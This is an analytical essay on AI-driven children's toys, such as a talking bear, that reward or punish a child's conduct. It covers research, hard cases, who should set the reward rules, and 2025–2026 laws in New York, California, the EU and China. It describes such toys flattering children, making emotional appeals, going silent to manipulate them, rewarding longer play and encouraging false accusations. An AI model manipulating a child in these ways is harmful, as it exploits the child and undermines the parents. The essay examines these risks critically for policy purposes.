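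In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), Wang, Bartneck and colleagues tested whether people judge as Sparrow does. They had 146 American adults read about people treating robots in ways that ranged from very bad to very good, then rate each person's virtue and how permissible the act was. The curve that best fitted the ratings was symmetrical, which didn't support Sparrow's hypothesis. However, answers to the permissibility questions were inconsistent with one another (a reliability of 0.288, when researchers usually want at least 0.7). Sparrow also thinks that people *should* judge this way, which a survey can't refute.

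Sparrow allows that kindness to a robot might be real kindness if the person reasonably mistakes it for a creature with feelings. He considers this exception rare, but he is thinking of ordinary adults. Many five-year-olds believe that robots have feelings, and at that age the mistake seems reasonable. A girl who tucks her robot bear in so that it won't be cold may be showing real kindness.

The bear's rule is mostly about her kindness to Sam, who can benefit from it. Sparrow's objection applies when the bear directs her kindness towards itself, for example by rewarding her for comforting it after she has grabbed Sam's truck. He accepts that there might be a case for robots that encourage kindness if they made people kinder to one another. But he adds that cruelty to such robots would then presumably spread to people too, so a company can't claim one effect and dismiss the other.

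### Three hard cases

If the bear announces its rule about grabbing, as in the version closest to time-out, most of the deception is gone. But a toy can be open about a cruel rule, such as "I stop playing when you cry." Borenstein and Arkin also ask whether it is acceptable to manipulate somebody who knows about it, and a lonely child may know how the bear works and still feel unable to risk losing it. The announced silence seems acceptable if the rule covers only snatching, the child's parents have agreed to it and she has other company. An adult should still be able to overrule the bear when it makes a mistake.

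A bear that rewards honesty raises a different problem when the child reports something her parent has done. She might say that her father lied about her age to get a cheaper ticket, or that he hits her brother. If the bear rewards these reports, it encourages accusations, whether or not they are true. In 2000 Sena Garven, James Wood and Roy Malpass questioned children aged five to seven about a man who had visited their classroom. When the interviewer praised accusations and showed disappointment at denials, children agreed with 35% of the false accusations, compared with 12% otherwise. The children tended to repeat these false accusations in a later interview, after the praise had stopped.

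The child may also think she is telling the bear a secret. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that a robot might not be able to keep a child's report of abuse from her parents until it reached the authorities. If the bear sends transcripts to a parent's phone, rewarding her for speaking up could put her in danger. The bear should respond calmly, offer no game or special praise, and encourage her to talk to another adult she trusts. A company that expects such reports also needs trained people to handle them and a plan that doesn't begin by alerting the parent she has accused.

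The last case is a child who has no patient adult. Her mother works nights, her grandfather shouts, and the bear is the only one who asks how Sam felt. Sharkey and Sharkey consider a more extreme case, the severe neglect in Romanian orphanages, and conclude that a robot would probably be better than nothing, but only as a last resort. They draw on Harry Harlow's experiments with baby monkeys in the 1950s. Monkeys given a cloth-covered dummy as a mother clung to it and explored more bravely when it was there, but still grew up with serious social problems. In later experiments, monkeys raised with dogs did better.

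They also worry that "better than nothing" will become an excuse for not hiring staff when money is short, as when a nursery buys ten bears instead of hiring the assistant it needs. But refusing this girl a bear won't give her mother a day job. She probably has more to gain from its questions about Sam than a child whose parents ask them every evening. She also has more to lose from its silence, because nobody else is there to comfort her or notice that the bear was wrong, so her bear should keep asking the questions but stop going silent.

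## Who should decide what the machine rewards?

Somebody has to turn off the bear's silences if it is to keep asking that girl about Sam. Her mother could do it if the company gave her a setting. The company could do it for every child, and a legislature could require the change or ban the bear. But anyone who can improve the rule could also make it worse, so each of them needs some justification for deciding.

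A toy bear could reward a child for sharing, saying her prayers, obeying adults, or playing with it longer. The software would be almost the same in each case. These four rules help to compare the claims about who should decide.

### Parents

Parents have the most familiar claim. In *Family Values* (2014), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift base it on the relationship between parent and child. Children need a close relationship with an adult who loves them and has authority over them, and many adults have a strong interest in being that person. The relationship would suffer if parents had to hide what they cared about, so a father may take his daughter to church. But Brighouse and Swift don't think parents have a general right to shape a child's values.

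Their argument gives more support to a mother who prays with her daughter than to one who sets a bear to praise the girl for praying alone. The bear may influence the girl's beliefs just as much, but it does so without mother and daughter doing anything together. The case for rewarding the girl when she shares depends less on their relationship, because she owes Sam some fairness whatever her family believes.

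In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Matthew Clayton compares parents' power with the state's, since a child doesn't choose her parents and can't leave them. He argues that if a government may not impose a religion on citizens who could reasonably reject it, parents may not enrol a child in one either, though they may teach her to treat others justly. Clayton would therefore accept a reward for sharing but not one for prayer, even if both parents wanted it. Critics answer that this would rule out much of family life, and that people who grow up in a religion often leave it. Their answer is more convincing for saying grace at dinner than for a machine that praises a child each time she prays.

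Some parents also choose bad rules, and a five-year-old has nobody to appeal to. "Reward her when she does what a grown-up tells her" sounds harmless and would probably sell well, but it would also reward her for keeping a secret from her mother when a grown-up tells her to. A careful parent could limit the rule to a few named adults and to requests such as coming in from the road.

Parents can choose what a toy rewards only if it has a setting for that. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) describes a November report by PIRG on chatbot toys with few or no parental controls. Without these controls, parents can still decide whether the toy is in the house, when it is on and what they say to the child afterwards, but they can't read its standing instructions or retrain the model.

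### Toy makers and model developers

A toy maker can't avoid setting some policy on what its toys reward, and it knows what their sensors can detect. It can also fix a mistake in every toy overnight. Parents who dislike its choices can buy a different toy.

A company that sells subscriptions or wants good usage figures has a conflict of interest, because it gains when children play longer. It is therefore the last party that should decide whether to reward longer play. Rewarding prayer is an easier case. A religious publisher could reasonably sell a bear that rewards prayer to families who want one, as long as the box makes this clear. But a company that added the same rule to an ordinary bear without telling parents would be deciding a family's religion for it.

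Makers say more about what their toys won't discuss than about what the toys reward. Curio, for instance, has advertised its guardrails. No maker appears to publish a list of the conduct its toy praises, ignores or penalises. Some may not know how their toys respond to a child's conduct, since much of that behaviour comes from a model that another company trained.

The developer of the underlying model has a claim to decide what a toy rewards because it alone can correct a tendency such as flattery in the model itself, and so in every toy that uses it. It can also cut off a customer, as OpenAI did with the maker of Kumma. But the developer knows little about any particular child, and a handful of developers could shape what most of the world's talking toys reward.

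Developers' published rules for minors mostly cover teenagers. OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to find support offline, and treat them neither as adults nor as small children. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18, but lets other companies build products for minors if they add safeguards such as age checks and content filters. Under these rules, a five-year-old can use these models only through another company's product, and that company must provide most of the protection.

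Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to addressing reinforcement. Under it, Claude should avoid flattery and avoid encouraging reliance that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection. That test is sensible for adults, but a five-year-old can't yet reflect in that way. Someone has to do it for her, and the constitution doesn't specify who. These documents also leave it largely to the toy's maker to decide whether the toy may reward prayer or obedience.

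### Schools

Amy Gutmann, in *Democratic Education* (1987), argued that parents, citizens and professional educators should share authority over education, because any one of them could abuse it if they held it alone. She also argued that a majority may not use education to stifle reasoned discussion of different ways to live, and may not exclude any child from an adequate education. Under these limits, a school board could adopt a robot that rewards taking turns, but not one that goes quiet whenever a child questions a rule.

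Unlike the company or the parent, a teacher can see Sam, so she can find out who had the truck first and overrule the machine on the spot. But a child can't put the school's robot in a cupboard, and a teacher with thirty pupils has an obvious use for a machine that rewards obedience. Whether the machine may reward religious practice depends on the type of school. The US Supreme Court has barred public schools from sponsoring prayer since 1962, while a private faith school may reward it. Longer use is also harder to judge in a classroom than at home, because ten more minutes with a maths tutor may be just what a pupil needs, and the supplier's usage figures wouldn't show whether the pupil learned anything.

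The fullest research on what the different parties want is Smakman's *Robots in Education* (2023), a Dutch study of the moral considerations of parents, teachers, the robot industry and others concerned with primary schools. The values that robots might undermine included privacy, friendship, human contact and equal access. A survey sorted people into five groups by attitude: enthusiasts, the practical, the troubled, sceptics and the "mindfully positive". Role, age, education and income all affected which group a person was likely to belong to. So a company that consults parents will hear several views, and if it consults only well-educated parents, those views may not be representative.

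Smakman also interviewed teachers who already used robots in their daily work. They saw little threat to children's social and emotional development, but new problems could arise if children used robots every day without a teacher, as they might use a toy bear in their bedroom. The robots in Dutch schools mostly followed scripts, so the teachers' experience is less reassuring about toys that generate their own responses.

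Smakman's thesis includes a code of conduct for robot tutors in primary schools. A code like this can help a head teacher decide whether to buy a robot and when a teacher should be present, but it can't bind the manufacturer and doesn't apply outside school. The research was about whether and how to use robots, so even if people agreed on human contact or privacy, a school would still have to choose which conduct the robot praises.

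### The state

Only the state can bind every company, including those whose customers don't complain, or protect a child whose parents chose a bad rule. Unlike a toy company, a democratic state also answers to voters.

A government that can require toys to reward honesty can also require them to reward loyalty to the government. John Stuart Mill's fear of schools that mould everyone alike applies even more to a toy that talks to a child in bed. Clayton's argument against imposing a religion also applies directly to the state. The state therefore has a much stronger case for forbidding a few rewards than for choosing the rest. It can reasonably ban toys from rewarding a child for keeping secrets or for staying when the child wants to leave. Public schools can reasonably teach sharing, but a law requiring every toy to reward it would be an odd use of state power.

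States can control sale, data, disclosure and penalties. They can't listen to every conversation, and shouldn't want to.

### The child

The child has a claim to a say in the decision because her own character is at stake. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters that affect them. Adults must take those views seriously, in line with the child's age and maturity, but the article doesn't give children the final decision.

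If a five-year-old had the final say, she might well choose a song after every sentence and no bedtime. The toy also partly shapes her preferences. If it has rewarded her for staying, her wish for a longer session is weak evidence that it is good for her.

But she has more practical control than the others might think. She can walk away from the bear, test it, find the loophole in its rule or tell it what it wants to hear. In the ToyTalk workshop, children aged seven to nine wrote rules for their own toys. At five, she can usefully contest a rule even if she can't write one. A good policy should leave room for objections such as "Sam took it first" and "I don't want to pray with Bear".

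### Where agreement ends

The table gives each party's claim to set each rule, on the arguments above.

| Who would set it | Sharing | Prayer | Obedience to adults | Longer play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents | Strong | Disputed | Good, for named adults and safe requests | Weak, though they may set time limits |
| Toy maker | As an option for parents | Only in a toy sold for that purpose | Weak | None, because it profits |
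| Model developer | Weak, beyond general kindness | None | None | None |
| School | Strong | Only in a faith school | Good, for rules with reasons | Only if it helps learning |
| State | Through schools | None | None | It may forbid the reward |
| Child | May dispute a case | May refuse | May ask why | May stop, but not demand more |

Nearly everyone can accept a machine that rewards sharing, though some may object when the toy to be shared is a child's birthday present. People who disagree about prayer disagree about how to live, and more research on AI toys won't settle that. Most families approve of obedience in general but would object to some of the acts it covers. The company and the child are the two parties most likely to want longer play, so the market alone is unlikely to remove rewards for it.

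### American law in December 2026

New York and California have banned the sale of toys like the bear. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on 24 November 2026, and it takes effect on 22 February 2027, after the Christmas season. The New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) bars anyone from making, distributing or selling a children's toy that contains an "AI companion". According to Hughes, the ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under. Companies face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that a child was hurt. The ban lapses after five years.

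This law governs the sale of toys regardless of what they reward, so a bear that praises sharing is as illegal as one that begs a child to stay. An earlier New York law defines an AI companion as a system that remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a conversation on personal matters. A bear with a hand-coded rule and no memory probably falls outside that definition, so it could still be sold with its two-minute silence.

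In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, the sponsor of the five-year ban said the pause would let experts study the toys' effects on children and create protections. The first draft of the companion bill ordered an interagency study, but the later versions in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) dropped it. The five years could therefore pass without anyone running the experiments that parents and legislators would need.

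California's ban on toys that include a companion chatbot, signed on 10 September 2026, lasts until 1 January 2031. It covers toys for children under 16 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026), though an earlier draft set the age at 18 (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026). Again, the law governs only sales. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, so a speaker that praises a child for saying "please" could remain legal. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objected that the ban would deny children potentially beneficial technology. The objection is fair for a bear that asks how Sam felt, although nobody has yet shown that such a bear does any good.

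Both states also passed laws on how chatbots behave with minors, and these do reach some reinforcement. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that companies may not offer to anyone they know is under 18. Several of them would change the bear:

- It may not flatter the child.
- It may not make emotional appeals or suggest that it has human emotions, which rules out "That made me sad."
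- It may not imply that it is an authority figure, so "Mum says Bear decides when we tidy up" is out.
- It may not ask unprompted questions about the child's own emotions. "What's Sam doing with the truck?" is probably fine.
- It may not use personal matters that the child told it in an earlier session, so it can't bring up yesterday's quarrel.

The law has no exception for parents who consent. It also does little to restrict the bear's two-minute silence, because nearly all the features it bans involve what a chatbot generates. The attorney general can ban other features by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. The law bans outputs that prioritise optimising engagement over the product's safety guardrails, so a daily bonus of gems that encourages longer play may be legal if it doesn't break those guardrails. A bear could also praise a child for praying, as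 long as it didn't present the praise as its own opinion.

This law will still matter after the toy ban begins, because the ban lets children keep the bears they already have. A company that keeps running a bear bought for Christmas will have to remove the banned features or face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck points out that several of the ban's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." "You gave Sam a turn" is plainly a description and "You're the kindest girl in the world" is plainly flattery, but "That was kind" could be either. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would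 cover educational tools. It might, for example, have covered a tutor that praises effort.

California's Adam's Law has a more flexible test. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), most of which applies from 1 July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from giving a child excessive praise "disproportionate to the context", discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. By default, memory and notifications are off, and a child can use the chatbot for at most an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Independent auditors must check compliance, and companies must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

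Adam's Law therefore governs some reinforcement as well as data, time and content. But the harms companies have to assess are physical, financial or severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination, which do not include a child learning to share only when a machine is listening.

California nearly regulated the schedule of rewards. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025) describes a draft that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. Legislators removed this requirement, along with compulsory outside audits, before the bill passed, according to the technology site Built In. The requirement would have been hard to apply to a toy that runs on a language model, because such a toy gives unpredictable rewards anyway. A workable version would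 have to distinguish rewards that are unpredictable by design, as in a slot machine, from those that are unpredictable by accident, as when a toy mishears a child.

Federal law mostly governs data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions a separate federal bill on AI toys and a Maryland bill that died.

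### Europe, China and the United Nations

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on reinforcement. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, if they materially distort a person's behaviour and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines include the example of a toy that gives children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Another example is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

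The ban applies only to significant harm. It would cover a toy bear that praised a child for jumping off higher and higher shelves, and it might cover one that kept her up every night. Rewarding sharing, prayer or ordinary obedience would almost certainly be legal. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A classroom robot therefore couldn't withhold praise because a pupil's face looked bored, though a toy at home could.

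The EU's new toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health as well as physical dangers. It also gives each toy a digital product passport with information about its compliance. Under this product safety law, a manufacturer might have to consider whether the bear's silence distresses children, but it wouldn't have to publish what triggers the silence. If the EU ever required that disclosure, the passport would be a convenient place for it.

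Smakman recalls that Germany's telecoms regulator banned the talking doll My Friend Cayla in 2017 because anyone nearby could use it to listen in on conversations. The ban was unrelated to the doll's moral influence.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar providers of human-like AI services from designing them with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. Providers would have to let users leave easily, remind them to take a break after two hours, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. These provisions would govern some of the ways a product rewards a child for playing longer. The draft also told providers to use training data in line with core socialist values, so the state would be adding its own influence on children while restraining that of companies.

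The broadest statement comes from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which asks states in General Comment 25 (2021), on the digital environment, to ensure that automated systems are not used to influence children's behaviour or emotions. The passage is about freedom of thought, so it is more plausible to read it as targeting manipulation than all influence. A literal reading would forbid the bear and most tutoring programs. General comments also aren't binding, and the United States has never ratified the Convention they interpret.

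| Rule | What it governs | What happens to the bear's sharing rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York and California toy bans | Sale | Illegal to sell with the bear, whatever it rewards |
| New York law on chatbot features | Content, use of personal information, some reinforcement | Plain praise survives, flattery and hurt feelings don't |
| Adam's Law, California | Content, data, time, some reinforcement | Proportionate praise survives |
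| EU AI Act | Reinforcement that risks significant harm | Almost certainly legal |
| EU toy safety regulation | Product safety, including mental health | Legal unless the silence is a safety risk |
| China's December 2025 draft | Content, consent, dependence | Legal with safeguards |
| General Comment 25 | Reinforcement, but not binding | Doubtful |

### Ways to divide the authority

The simplest approach is for the law to set a few limits and leave everything else to companies and parents. Legislators could forbid machines from rewarding children for keeping secrets, staying after a goodbye, spending money or doing something dangerous, and these limits would have wide support. Such a list is easy to understand, but companies can get round it. If the law bans sad goodbyes, for example, a company can offer a cliffhanger instead. New York's experience also shows that a list of banned outputs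 can miss harm done by saying nothing. Nor do limits help in the ordinary case, where a lawful reward rule suits one family but not another.

Disclosing the defaults would deal with some of that. Every reinforcement policy has four parts, which would fit on a box: "Praises your child when she says she has shared. Goes silent for two minutes when it hears a protest. Cannot see who grabbed. We wrote this rule, and you can turn it off." A parent who read this would know more than most buyers of AI toys do. But many people don't read boxes, and most who do will keep the default. The model's own habits are a larger problem. If the bear also praised the child's excuses for grabbing, a label that listed only praise for sharing would be accurate but misleading.

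Parents could then choose from a menu within the legal limits. One family might turn on praise for sharing, another might add bedtime prayers, and neither could turn on a reward for obeying whichever adult is in the room. This accommodates disagreement over prayer better than a single rule would. Clayton would object that the menu lets parents use a machine to do what they shouldn't do themselves. The menu also depends on parents agreeing with each other. If a girl's father turns on the prayers every other weekend and her mother turns them off again, the bear's settings become one more thing for them to fight about, and the girl may learn to pray only at her father's house. Parents who want strict obedience are also the most likely to choose the harshest setting.

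Independent testers could check how a toy responds to pairs of opposite statements, different ways of saying goodbye, and excuses for grabbing. They would need to repeat each test many times because the replies vary. If a toy approved of an excuse for grabbing in 5% of conversations, testers would need 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once, and about 1,200 to cover twenty situations equally well. Software can run that many in an afternoon, but testers would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. Companies may also learn to pass the test, and a company that pays its own auditor has a conflict of interest. Under Adam's Law, audit reports are confidential when the attorney general obtains them, so parents can't use them to compare products. Testing a toy's replies also can't show what a child learns from them.

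Children could have a say both before the toy goes on sale and at home. Companies could involve them in testing, as Adam's Law requires for safety features, and ask them what they think the bear wants. At home, the bear could have a switch that any child can use, answer "Why did you stop?" honestly, and give the child a way to call an adult when she thinks the bear is wrong. But children who take part in tests tend to be confident and have willing parents, and companies can collect children's opinions and ignore them. A five-year-old may also use the switch to silence the bear every time it mentions Sam. That seems acceptable, since her father can mention Sam instead.

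These measures would work better together. The law would forbid rewards for longer play. The bear's praise for sharing would be off by default, and parents would see the four parts of the rule before turning it on. Parents could choose to include prayer, but the child could decline it without losing a game or the bear's attention. The bear could reward obedience only to named adults, and no setting could make it discourage the child from telling someone about an instruction that worried her. Testers would publish how often the toy departed from its label.

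The cost would fall hardest on small makers, and a big company with a cautious, dull bear might end up with most of the market. Dividing authority also lets each party blame another. If a bear praises a girl for locking Sam out of the house, the toy maker can blame the model, the developer can blame the maker's instructions, and both can blame a setting that her mother chose. The mother cannot find out who is right. The law could make the company that sold the bear responsible to her first, and leave it to recover the cost from the developer.
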